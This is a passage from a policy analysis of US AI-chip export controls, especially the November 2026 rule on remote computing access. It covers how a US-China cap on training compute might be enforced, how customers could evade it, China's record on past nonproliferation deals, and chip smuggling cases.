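Large cloud companies could have applied for a general approval to build data centres abroad. An approved American company would have had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. It would also have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the approval. The text of these conditions is on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations.

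Officials can check a national cap by counting deliveries, without knowing how the chips are used, so the cap could not have enforced a limit on training. A country with its full 50,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 58 days. A cap low enough to prevent this would also deny chips to the country's hospitals and banks.

One part of the Diffusion Rule did depend on training. It put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. If someone abroad had trained such a model on advanced American chips, the rule treated it as a direct product of American technology, so the United States was claiming authority over the finished model as well as the chip. But the control applied when somebody exported or transferred the weights, so a government that trained a model and used it at home would have had little need to ask permission.

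In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it and issued guidance instead. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", a sign of a possible violation that the supplier should investigate. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List if the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance came close to a check on what customers were training, but only for customers from China or another embargoed country.

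### What the November 2026 rule requires

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The press release announcing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), notes, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

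Its central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that provides too much computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Tencent counts as Chinese. BIS reviews applications case by case.

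"Too much" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives its TPP:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. At $30,000 each they would cost about $23 million, and they could complete a run of roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The threshold does not rise as chips improve, and National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s exceed it. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would have been about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 45 times.

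Suppose a Japanese operator has owned 5,000 H100s for two years. It rents 400 to a Chinese bank and 300 to a Chinese games company. These 700 chips total about 11.1 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence. Then a third Chinese company asks for 100 chips, which would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP. The operator must get a licence before it agrees, even though nobody is shipping anything, because BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within Japan. WilmerHale explain that this duty falls on whoever has the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them.

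Moving the third customer to another building would not necessarily help, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", which it defines as separate sites that share computing work as a unified whole, through their own cables or digital connections. Having a Japanese firm rent the chips on the Chinese company's behalf would not help either. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts computing for a customer from any country if that customer is training models for a company from an embargoed country or supplying models to one.

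The rule has some large gaps. It exempts computing used only for recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays, if the supplier reports the arrangement. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported. Section 744.24 alone would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 chips in Virginia.

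#### What sellers have to find out

BIS can't monitor every data centre, so it requires companies selling chips or servers to obtain information about a data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who the customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must be able to show BIS this information. It must also warn the data centre that a later change to a restricted use needs a licence.

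Under export law, a seller that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as "knowing" it. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that wants more Nvidia chips therefore has a strong reason to keep good records about its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on chips such as the H200 requires even Chinese buyers to have customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access.

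Data centres that already provided "significant" computing to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that carries on without one could face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster expect companies to use the comment period, which ends on 19 January, to argue about the threshold and how BIS adds sites together, both of which BIS could still change.

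### Five listed countries and the Emirates

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers any advanced chip, whoever will use it. BIS considers how good each country's own export controls are and how well its government works with American enforcement officials, so in effect it judges the country as well as the buyer.

American companies are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers must file a monthly report listing the chip model, quantity, performance and destination, as well as the companies involved and their ultimate parents, according to National Law Review. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without needing licences. But it would still need a licence to rent more than 757 H100s to Chinese companies, because section 744.24 has no exemption for American operators.

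Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement for the five countries and the United Arab Emirates, while most other law firms mention only the five. The firms seem to differ mainly over what counts as new, since the Emirates already needed licences. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that in July BIS took the country off two of its restricted lists but still required licences for advanced chips, except for approved recipients. When BIS abolished the worldwide requirement in November, it presumably had to add the Emirates separately to keep the July arrangement.

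The approved recipients are Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries. The approval for agencies doesn't cover government-owned corporations. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Washington apparently hopes to gain the ordinary authority over them that a government has over companies based in its territory.

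Even an approved recipient must obey the end-use rules, which now include section 744.24. This combination would make sense for a two-party deal, because a country that protects the technology could get chips with little paperwork but would still have to meet a condition on how its data centres use them.

### Can Washington license a service?

BIS earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November rule formally keeps this distinction, since the licence it requires is still for the hardware. But Jones Day notes that whether a company needs a licence can now depend on the services it provides with that hardware.

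The legal argument for the rule is stronger than this history suggests. American export law already treats a change in a product's end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, which the government can license. For example, a centrifuge's end use changes if it moves from a dairy to a weapons laboratory, even if the same company owns both. BIS can argue that a data centre's end use also changes when it switches from serving local banks to serving Tencent.

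That argument fits new customers better than existing ones. If Tencent has rented the same chips since 2025, their use has not changed, so it is hard to say what transfer the operator would need a licence for. WilmerHale point out that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt companies from.

BIS also claims that it had already barred much of this business. It now reads "for an entity" in the 2023 rule to include chips for a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user is a company from an embargoed country. BIS defines a primary user as one that uses more than half the computing. It says the control "is not, and has never been limited" to companies that receive the hardware, and that companies that broke the rule under this reading should report themselves.

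This is hard to reconcile with what BIS had said before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, restated that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023. It did not mention rented computing, and it said that it did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. An operator in Jakarta could reasonably have concluded that its business was legal. Foreign buyers will also have noticed that terms they thought they understood could change after they had spent the money.

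The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, would let the government control remote access to technology through cloud services. A company challenging the rule in court would surely cite BIS's support for the bill. The bill had backing from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. Like the MATCH Act, it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

A joint AI limit would probably need an act of Congress, because export law can't cap training inside the United States and China would hardly accept a limit that left out American data centres. The same act could also settle whether the US government may control computing that someone rents abroad.

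### Rewriting the rule for a joint limit

If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, American officials could keep much of section 744.24 when adapting it to enforce the cap in other countries. The licence requirement would still attach to the chips, wherever in the world they are, and cover changes of use. An operator's silence would still count against the supplier. But the rule would depend mainly on what the customer is training instead of who owns the customer.

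| | The November 2026 rule | A version for the joint cap |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Companies from Macau and 22 embargoed countries | Everyone, including American and Chinese companies |
| What the threshold measures | Computing capacity the customers can use at one time | Total computing spent on one model |
| What operators must find out | Who owns or controls each customer | What each large customer is training, and how much computing the model has already had |
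| Data centres covered | Those outside the United States | All of them, using domestic law in the United States and China |

The second row is the easiest to fix. TPP measures speed, while the cap limits total computation, so officials have to account for time. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours (32,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they could track each customer's total without new equipment or access to anyone's files.

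A cloud operator might have to question any customer who reached a tenth of the cap, or 7 million H100-hours, which is 3,200 chips running for 90 days. Few organisations rent that much, and the operator probably already knows them well. But if the deal used MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth would be only 69,000 H100-hours, or 32 chips for 90 days. Operators would then have to question many universities, hospitals and ordinary software companies, and they would not read most of the answers.

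#### What a cloud provider could observe

The operator also has to distinguish AI training from other work. To do this, it can measure how much electricity the servers use and how much data passes between them, even when the customer rents whole machines and encrypts everything on them.

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Each group of chips processes a different batch of text and works out how the model's parameters should change, and then the groups combine their changes before the next step. Thousands of chips compute and communicate in step with each other, day and night, for weeks. When a model is answering users, the servers handle separate requests, with little traffic between most of them, and demand usually falls while the users are asleep.

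An operator could use these signs to notice a run that might break the cap, but they would not prove that it did, since weather simulations also make thousands of chips work in step. An operator that looked only for this pattern would also miss much of reinforcement learning, the part that runs on separate servers and looks a lot like answering users.

To be more certain, the operator would need information from inside the machines. The customer could declare what it was training and keep records of the run, and an inspector could repeat a short part of it on other chips to check that the results matched. The inspector would need access to the training data and the partly trained model, which are the customer's most valuable secrets. Developers would be reluctant to show these to a competitor's cloud division, and even more reluctant to show them to American and Chinese officials.

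An operator could avoid most of these difficulties by refusing very large rentals to anyone who would not accept an inspection. Legitimate customers would lose some privacy, and a few would lose the service. If the cap on uninspected rentals were high, these losses might be tolerable because they would affect so few customers.

#### Splitting the work

Suppose a company in Chile wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without being noticed. It could rent 757 H100s from each of 43 operators, enough to finish the run in about 90 days if all the chips worked as one machine. Each operator would see a medium-sized customer using about 1.6 million H100-hours, well below the level at which the operator would have to ask questions.

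Training across several data centres would be slower for the company. The connections between data centres are far slower than the network inside one, so chips at different sites would spend much longer waiting for one another's corrections. Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train for a while before it exchanges results, though this tends to make the training less efficient. The run might take much longer than 90 days, and it would take even longer if the sites were on different continents.

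BIS wrote its definition of linked data centres to stop operators from dividing their own capacity in this way. But here the customer would do the linking with its own software, and each operator might not know about the other 42. According to the law firms, BIS's threshold also applies to a data centre or a linked group, so one Chinese company could apparently do something similar today by renting a modest number of chips from each of many unconnected operators.

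Operators would have to report large customers to a shared register that added up each customer's computing use across operators. Supplier states could make reporting a condition of selling the chips. But the register would need nearly all operators to take part and would contain commercially sensitive information about companies in dozens of countries.

Splitting the run over time would cost the company much less. It could use 9% of the computing cap with one operator, save the weights, and continue training with the next, using another 9% each time. After eleven operators the model would have had 99% of the permitted computing, and a twelfth could take it over the cap. Each operator would see what looked like a complete run, safely below the cap. The only clue would be the file the company loaded at the start, and an operator that can't read the customer's files wouldn't know it contained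 a partly trained model. A declaration would therefore have to cover the model's whole history, including any open-weight model it started from.

#### Hiding the customer

A shared register fails if one customer rents under many names. The Chilean company could set up 43 shell companies, each with a different director. They could rent the chips separately and give the results to their real owner.

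Under the November rule, operators are supposed to identify the owners behind such arrangements, and BIS says it wrote the ownership test partly to catch companies that restructure or spin off subsidiaries. But a cap that applied to everyone would require a test that is harder to apply. Someone checking for Chinese control can stop after finding a parent company in Shanghai. Under the cap, no nationality would be suspicious in itself, so the checker would need to discover that 43 unremarkable companies had the same owner.

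Banks check their customers under laws against money laundering, with large compliance departments and government ownership registers to help them, and criminals still get through. Cloud companies have one advantage over banks, which is that a large training run must use a lot of computing somewhere, whereas a payment can be kept small to hide it. An investigator could start with the biggest unexplained users and trace their owners, which is much more practical than checking every new account.

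The investigator would still need help from the country where the shell companies were registered, and a country outside the deal has not promised any. The supplier states could withhold chips from data centres that rented to companies with unidentified owners, but this would also penalise ordinary businesses in countries with poor company records.

#### When the operator is the customer

Customer checks do not work against a government that trains models in its own data centre, because the operator already knows what it is training and has no reason to report itself.

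An abandoned American scheme would be a better starting point for these cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply for general approval to receive chips. Applicants had to disclose their current and likely customers, explain their security, report regularly and accept on-site inspections by American officials. The host government might also have to give assurances, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The November 2026 rule abolished this scheme too.

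A joint version could also require buyers to promise not to exceed the cap and to let inspectors examine records of their largest runs. A government that wanted 30,000 chips for a national data centre might accept this in return for reliable deliveries. If it later turned the inspectors away, the suppliers could refuse new chips, repairs and software updates. But the 30,000 chips it already had would keep working, and they could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months.

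## Whether China would help enforce limits on other countries

A threat to cut off chips, repairs and software works only if the threatened government can't buy them elsewhere. If China would sell to that government, the government could expel inspectors without losing its supply. The third premise, joint will, is that the US and China would both refuse to sell to such a government, even when one of them stood to gain a lot from the sale.

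### The two-supplier problem

When two chip suppliers agree to refuse a buyer, each could gain by breaking the agreement. The one that sells gets the whole order and the buyer's goodwill, while the other loses the business and still faces the consequences of whatever the buyer does with the chips.

Suppose a country outside the deal wants enough accelerators to break the cap. A supplier that gets the whole order gains 6 units, counting both profit and influence, and each gains 3 if the two share it. If the country gets the chips, the danger costs each power 4 units, whoever sold them. With these invented numbers, the two powers end up with:

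| | China refuses | China sells |
|---|---|---|
| **US refuses** | US 0, China 0 | US −4, China 2 |
| **US sells** | US 2, China −4 | US −1, China −1 |

China does better by selling, whether the United States refuses to sell (2 instead of 0) or sells too (−1 instead of −4). The same is true of the United States. So both sell, even though both would be better off if neither did, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

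If the harm from the danger is 8 instead of 4, a lone seller ends up with 6 − 8 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets from refusing, so neither power has a reason to sell if the other refuses. But if China expects the United States to sell, it will sell too, because the country will get its chips anyway and taking half the order leaves China with −5 instead of −8. Joint refusal therefore holds if each power fears the danger more than it wants the sale and trusts the other to refuse. One less worried power can make joint refusal fail. If the harm is 8 for the United States but only 4 for China, China sells, and then the United States does too.

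Repeated dealings can keep both powers refusing to sell even at the lower cost. Suppose buyers arrive one after another, and once either power catches the other selling, both sell to everyone from then on. A power that cheats gains 2 from the first buyer and loses 1 on each later one. Let *p* be the chance, after each buyer, that another will come. The expected number of later buyers is *p*/(1 − *p*), and a power gains nothing by cheating if that is at least 2, which requires *p* to be at least two-thirds. If a power can sell to two buyers before the other notices, *p* has to be at least 82%. A shared register of chip sales would help by exposing cheating sooner.

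The two powers could also make refusing such sales a condition for something else they value. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, China could normally buy American chips. If losing that access would lower China's payoff by 3 units, a secret sale would leave it with −1 instead of 2.

Whether China would help depends partly on which buyers it would have to refuse, because an old ally can offer either government a great deal and a terrorist group very little.

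### China's objections to controls on other countries

China has told developing countries for years that it opposes this kind of arrangement. In 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution urging states not to let export controls get in the way of peaceful technology. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities, and it has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

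These offers also serve China's commercial interests. Nearly all Chinese models are open-source, which Brookings attributes to a strategy of embedding them in technology infrastructure at home and abroad. If China then joined the US in forbidding the same countries to train large models, it would lose much of the goodwill it has been working for. Influence may account for more of China's 6 units than profit does.

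Chinese officials condemned the November 2026 rule within a day. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American law that reaches abroad. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

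Some of China's opposition to the American rules would disappear under a deal. A joint scheme would have to apply those rules to customers in other countries instead of Chinese customers, and Beijing could then drop its complaint that the rules target China.

But China also objects to the method. In September 2026 the United States passed a law allowing tariffs of up to 100% on countries that import Russian oil or gas. The Chinese Commerce Ministry replied that it opposes penalties on countries for their dealings with a third party, and unilateral sanctions that lack United Nations authorisation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). China had its own interest in objecting, since it buys a lot of Russian oil, but a chip ban on Chile or Brazil would violate the same principle.

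The reference to the UN suggests a way around the objection. If the Security Council imposed the cap, enforcement would no longer be unilateral, and a binding resolution would also apply to countries that had never signed the deal. Resolution 1540 of 2004, which China voted for, is a partial precedent. It requires every state to have laws and export controls that help keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. But Britain, France and Russia could each veto a resolution on AI, and the cap would restrict all three.

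All these statements come from a time when China had accepted no limit of its own. If China agreed to stop training its largest models, it would have a new reason to care whether India or France overtook it, so its present objections may understate how willing it would be to enforce a deal. For now, though, former American official Chris McGuire said in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation.

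#### Laws against helping Washington

China has also made it legally risky for companies to carry out American controls. In May 2025, after BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law, China's Commerce Ministry replied that companies applying the restriction could break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Okun and Viterale, two consultants in Singapore, think Beijing could respond to the new rule in a similar way, which would leave some firms unable to obey both countries (*New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*).

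The legal basis has grown since then. Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) traces it from a list of "unreliable" foreign companies in 2020, through blocking rules and the sanctions law in 2021, to two State Council decrees in 2026. The more relevant decree, 835, lets the Ministry of Justice identify a foreign measure as improper extraterritorial jurisdiction and forbid people to comply with it. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) says that foreigners who help implement such a measure can be put on a "malicious entity list", and that Chinese companies harmed by the measure can sue. Penalties for those listed include asset freezes, fines and trade bans.

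Until recently these laws served mostly as a warning, but Beijing now uses them. It put 67 organisations on the unreliable list in 2025, up from three in 2024. On 2 May 2026 the Commerce Ministry issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules, telling people not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil (Global Times' *MOFCOM issues a ban*). In August the Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to assist with parts of a European Union investigation into the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

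Read literally, Decree 835 could complicate a joint scheme. If the United States required a Chilean company to have a licence to rent computing, and a Chinese cloud provider turned the company away for not having one, the provider might be helping to enforce a foreign measure. But the decree prohibits this only if the ministry has first identified the measure as improper. The ministry considers, among other things, whether a measure harms China, and it could decide not to identify this one as improper. Jones Day notes that Article 4 also allows governments to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction through treaties or diplomacy.

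A neater solution would be for the US and China each to apply the same conditions under their own laws, as the nuclear suppliers did. The Chinese provider would then be obeying a Chinese licence rule, and Beijing could keep denouncing long-arm jurisdiction, even though its own rule would work in much the same way. The blocking laws show that China won't help enforce American policy against Chinese interests, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat a policy it had helped to write.

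### China's record when it has agreed to refuse

#### Reactors for Pakistan

China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. In the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium, and in the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges. In May 1996, while the United States was considering sanctions over the magnets, China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards. The next year it agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, which helped bring into force a stalled agreement on American nuclear exports to China.

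China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. By then the group's guidelines ruled out selling a reactor to a country like Pakistan, which doesn't put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. China has still supplied two more reactors at Chashma and two at Karachi since then, and construction of another began at Chashma at the end of 2024. It argues that an agreement with Pakistan from before 2004 covers these sales. The United States has disputed this but has not stopped the sales.

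China followed the rules in part. The reactors it sold to Pakistan are under international inspection, but China did not require inspections of Pakistan's other nuclear facilities, which is close to the approach France wanted in 1975. The United States has also protected a friend, persuading the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception for India in 2008. China has since helped to keep India from becoming a member.

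China's record with Iran is encouraging for an AI deal, because China gave up a customer when it got something valuable from Washington in return. Its record with Pakistan suggests that it would still supply chips to a close partner, using paperwork to make the sale appear to follow the rules.

#### Sanctions on North Korea

North Korea is a harder test, because it is China's neighbour and treaty ally. China voted for every round of UN sanctions on it from 2006 to 2017. The last round, Resolution 2397, cut the cap on North Korea's refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year, and earlier resolutions that year banned its exports of coal, seafood and textiles. China enforced these rules seriously at first. Its customs figures show that imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90% in 2018.

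Enforcement then weakened. UN investigators reported that North Korean coal was still reaching Chinese waters and that ships were transferring fuel at sea. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions after new missile tests. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, ending it, and China abstained.

The strict period shows that China can shut down most of a trade when it wants to, even with an ally. But that period came when North Korea was testing bombs near the Chinese border and the United States was threatening war. An AI deal would also have to hold in calmer years, when China might worry less about a forbidden training run in a friendly country than about some other dispute with the United States.

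#### Drug ingredients for Mexico

Cooperation on fentanyl is in one respect a closer precedent, because it includes limits on Chinese exports to a third country. Criminal laboratories in Mexico make much of the fentanyl that Americans take, often from Chinese chemicals. In November 2025, shortly after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China began requiring licences to export 13 of these chemicals to the United States, Canada or Mexico. The United States halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen a year later that cooperation against narcotics had brought "positive results" and could go deeper on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity.

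China has cooperated with the United States on drug control before and then stopped. It put all fentanyl-related drugs under control in 2019, after an earlier agreement with Trump, but suspended counternarcotics talks in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed after the two countries' presidents met in November 2023. A similar fifteen-month break in cooperation on an AI deal would give a country outside the deal enough time to receive a shipment of chips and complete several large training runs.

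The precedent was also an easier case than AI would be. The Mexican government does not want to supply drug gangs, so China offended no important partner by requiring licences. Refusing to supply accelerators that the Mexican government had ordered for a national laboratory would offend that government.

#### Groups that neither government wants to arm

China and the United States agree most clearly on keeping AI from non-state groups. The Chinese initiative that opposes exclusive clubs also calls for joint work to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI. Brookings reports that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors. Neither government would gain much by arming such a group, and both would fear the result, so by the payoff table's logic both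 should refuse.

Control of chips helps least against small groups such as terrorists, because they can start from an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. To keep dangerous models from them, Beijing might have to stop Chinese companies from publishing those models. China would give up more by doing this than by refusing a few suspicious orders, and Brookings warns that it would see American pressure to do so as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry.

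### The tools Beijing already has

If China wanted to help, it would have the legal means. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and detailed regulations for dual-use goods followed four years later. The government can require licences for listed goods, put temporary controls on unlisted ones for up to two years, and block named foreign buyers. It could use these powers to control exports of Huawei's accelerators without claiming authority over foreign factories, because the chips would be shipped from China.

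China's export controls can also apply to goods that have already left the country. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry added ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, to its control list. Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use goods to these companies, and no one in any country may pass on Chinese-origin dual-use goods to them (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*). In this respect the list works much like the American Entity List.

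The rare-earth measure of October 2025 went further by covering goods made abroad. It is based on Article 49 of the dual-use regulations, and Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) calls it the ministry's first detailed interpretation of its powers abroad.

The measure, set out in the Commerce Ministry's (MOFCOM's) *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covers certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal that chipmakers use to coat wafers with thin films. If a Japanese company makes a $10,000 component with one of these magnets inside, and $10 of the component's value is listed Chinese rare earths, the company needs a Chinese licence to sell it to South Korea. Each seller must also give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content and the duties that come with it, so that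 the condition passes down the supply chain.

Under a clause in Notice 61, officials would decide case by case on items for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, and on items for research into AI with potential military uses. They would normally refuse foreign military users. A joint deal could add a condition about large training runs to a clause like this, though the condition would mainly affect companies that make chips and chipmaking tools.

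Whether China could enforce such a rule abroad is unknown, because the parts of Notice 61 about foreign-made goods have never been in force. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but on 7 November MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended them until 10 November 2026. Just before the suspension ran out, the commerce ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Trade Alert's *China* now lists 11 January as the start date.

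Beijing has been fairly careful in using these powers while it negotiates over trade. In August 2026 it answered a series of American restrictions by tightening controls on drone exports to the United States and blacklisting six organisations, and called the response "overall restrained" (China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026)). A week after its threats over the November chip rule, it extended a separate suspension of limits on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). China seems to value its minerals mainly as leverage in bargaining with Washington. It may not want to use up that leverage, or encourage foreign companies to find other suppliers, just to keep Chile below a training cap.

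### Would Washington refuse its own partners?

China would also have good reason to ask whether the United States, which has more chip sales to lose, would help enforce limits on other countries. Many of the countries most able to break a cap, such as Japan, South Korea, France, India and the United Arab Emirates, are American allies or partners.

The United States has put hard pressure on friendly governments before. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium, and it made Taiwan abandon nuclear weapons work in that decade and again in 1988. Both depended on American protection, and the threat of losing it was stronger than the threat of losing supplies. The United States also had a powerful motive, because a South Korean or Taiwanese bomb could have started a war that Americans would have had to fight. American leaders would be much less alarmed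 by a large language model trained in Seoul, unless they had come to believe that such models were dangerous in themselves.

The record on AI is mixed. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chips for many friendly countries, including some NATO allies. When the Trump administration dropped it, the Commerce Department complained that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The November 2026 rule lists five countries, including Thailand, a treaty ally, and Singapore, a close security partner. But Singapore may train whatever it likes on the chips it gets.

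In June 2026 the US government denied a technology to all foreigners at once when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most capable models. Brookings says the government has since lifted the controls on one, Fable 5, but still limits the other, Mythos 5, to approved American users. So Washington will keep a dangerous system even from its allies if it is worried enough. But the United States could still use and improve the models itself, whereas a joint cap with China would restrict both countries.

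Current US policy is mostly moving away from working with China to limit other countries' chips. The day after BIS issued the November rule, Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan, with whom he wants closer cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Sales to China have also undermined American promises of better access to chips for countries that side with the United States. When Washington reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips in May, the research institute ORF Middle East observed that these countries might ask what they had received in return. They would press the question harder if the United States then agreed with China to ration their chips.

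Nothing suggests that the two leaders have discussed any of this. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said they both thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When asked what that level was, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Trump*, 2026).

If the US and China did negotiate, each would probably want exceptions for friendly countries, as both have had in the nuclear trade. Exceptions would do more damage to a cap on AI, because a reactor in Pakistan supplies electricity to Pakistan, while a data centre in an exempt country can rent its chips to developers anywhere. One exempt country with cheap electricity could be enough to undermine the cap. The US and China could limit the damage by exempting only a government's own projects and applying the cap to all work that the country's data centres did for foreign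 customers. They would then have to trust the exempt government to keep the two kinds of work separate, and trust each other's judgement of that government.

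## Smuggling and hidden computing capacity

An outsider could try to get controlled chips from an authorised buyer even if the United States and China both refused to sell to it. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user or place that its licence or the law doesn't allow, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. The argument's fourth premise, no escape, depends partly on how much diversion would continue under a deal.

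### How chips reach forbidden buyers

Smugglers can use a false end user, a front company that orders servers supposedly for its own data centre and then passes them on to somebody else. They can also ship chips to the transit country named on the paperwork and re-export them from there. They often do both. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because they underestimate how well such tactics work together.

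Chips can also stay where they are while control of them changes. If a banned company secretly bought a Malaysian data centre, an inspector would still find every chip in its rack with the right serial number. (A Chinese firm that lawfully rents the same chips diverts nothing.)

Re-export sometimes shows up in trade statistics. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, since an exporter without a licence has to hide the destination from Malaysian customs, while the Chinese importer has little reason to hide the origin. But trade figures also differ for innocent reasons. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Hong Kong, Malaysia may count it as an export to Hong Kong and China as an import from Malaysia.

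Nvidia's sales figures for its financial year to January 2025 assigned each sale to the place where it sent the bill. Customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. If a cloud company's Singapore office pays $100 million for servers that go from Taiwan to Texas, the sale counts as Singaporean. The gap is therefore not evidence of smuggling, though a front company is harder to spot when the payer and the destination are routinely in different countries. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

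### The Super Micro indictment

The largest smuggling case so far involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China without licences: Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the company's founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

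According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The servers reached the company through Taiwan, and a shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

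The servers were supposed to be in Southeast Asia, where auditors might look for them. The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

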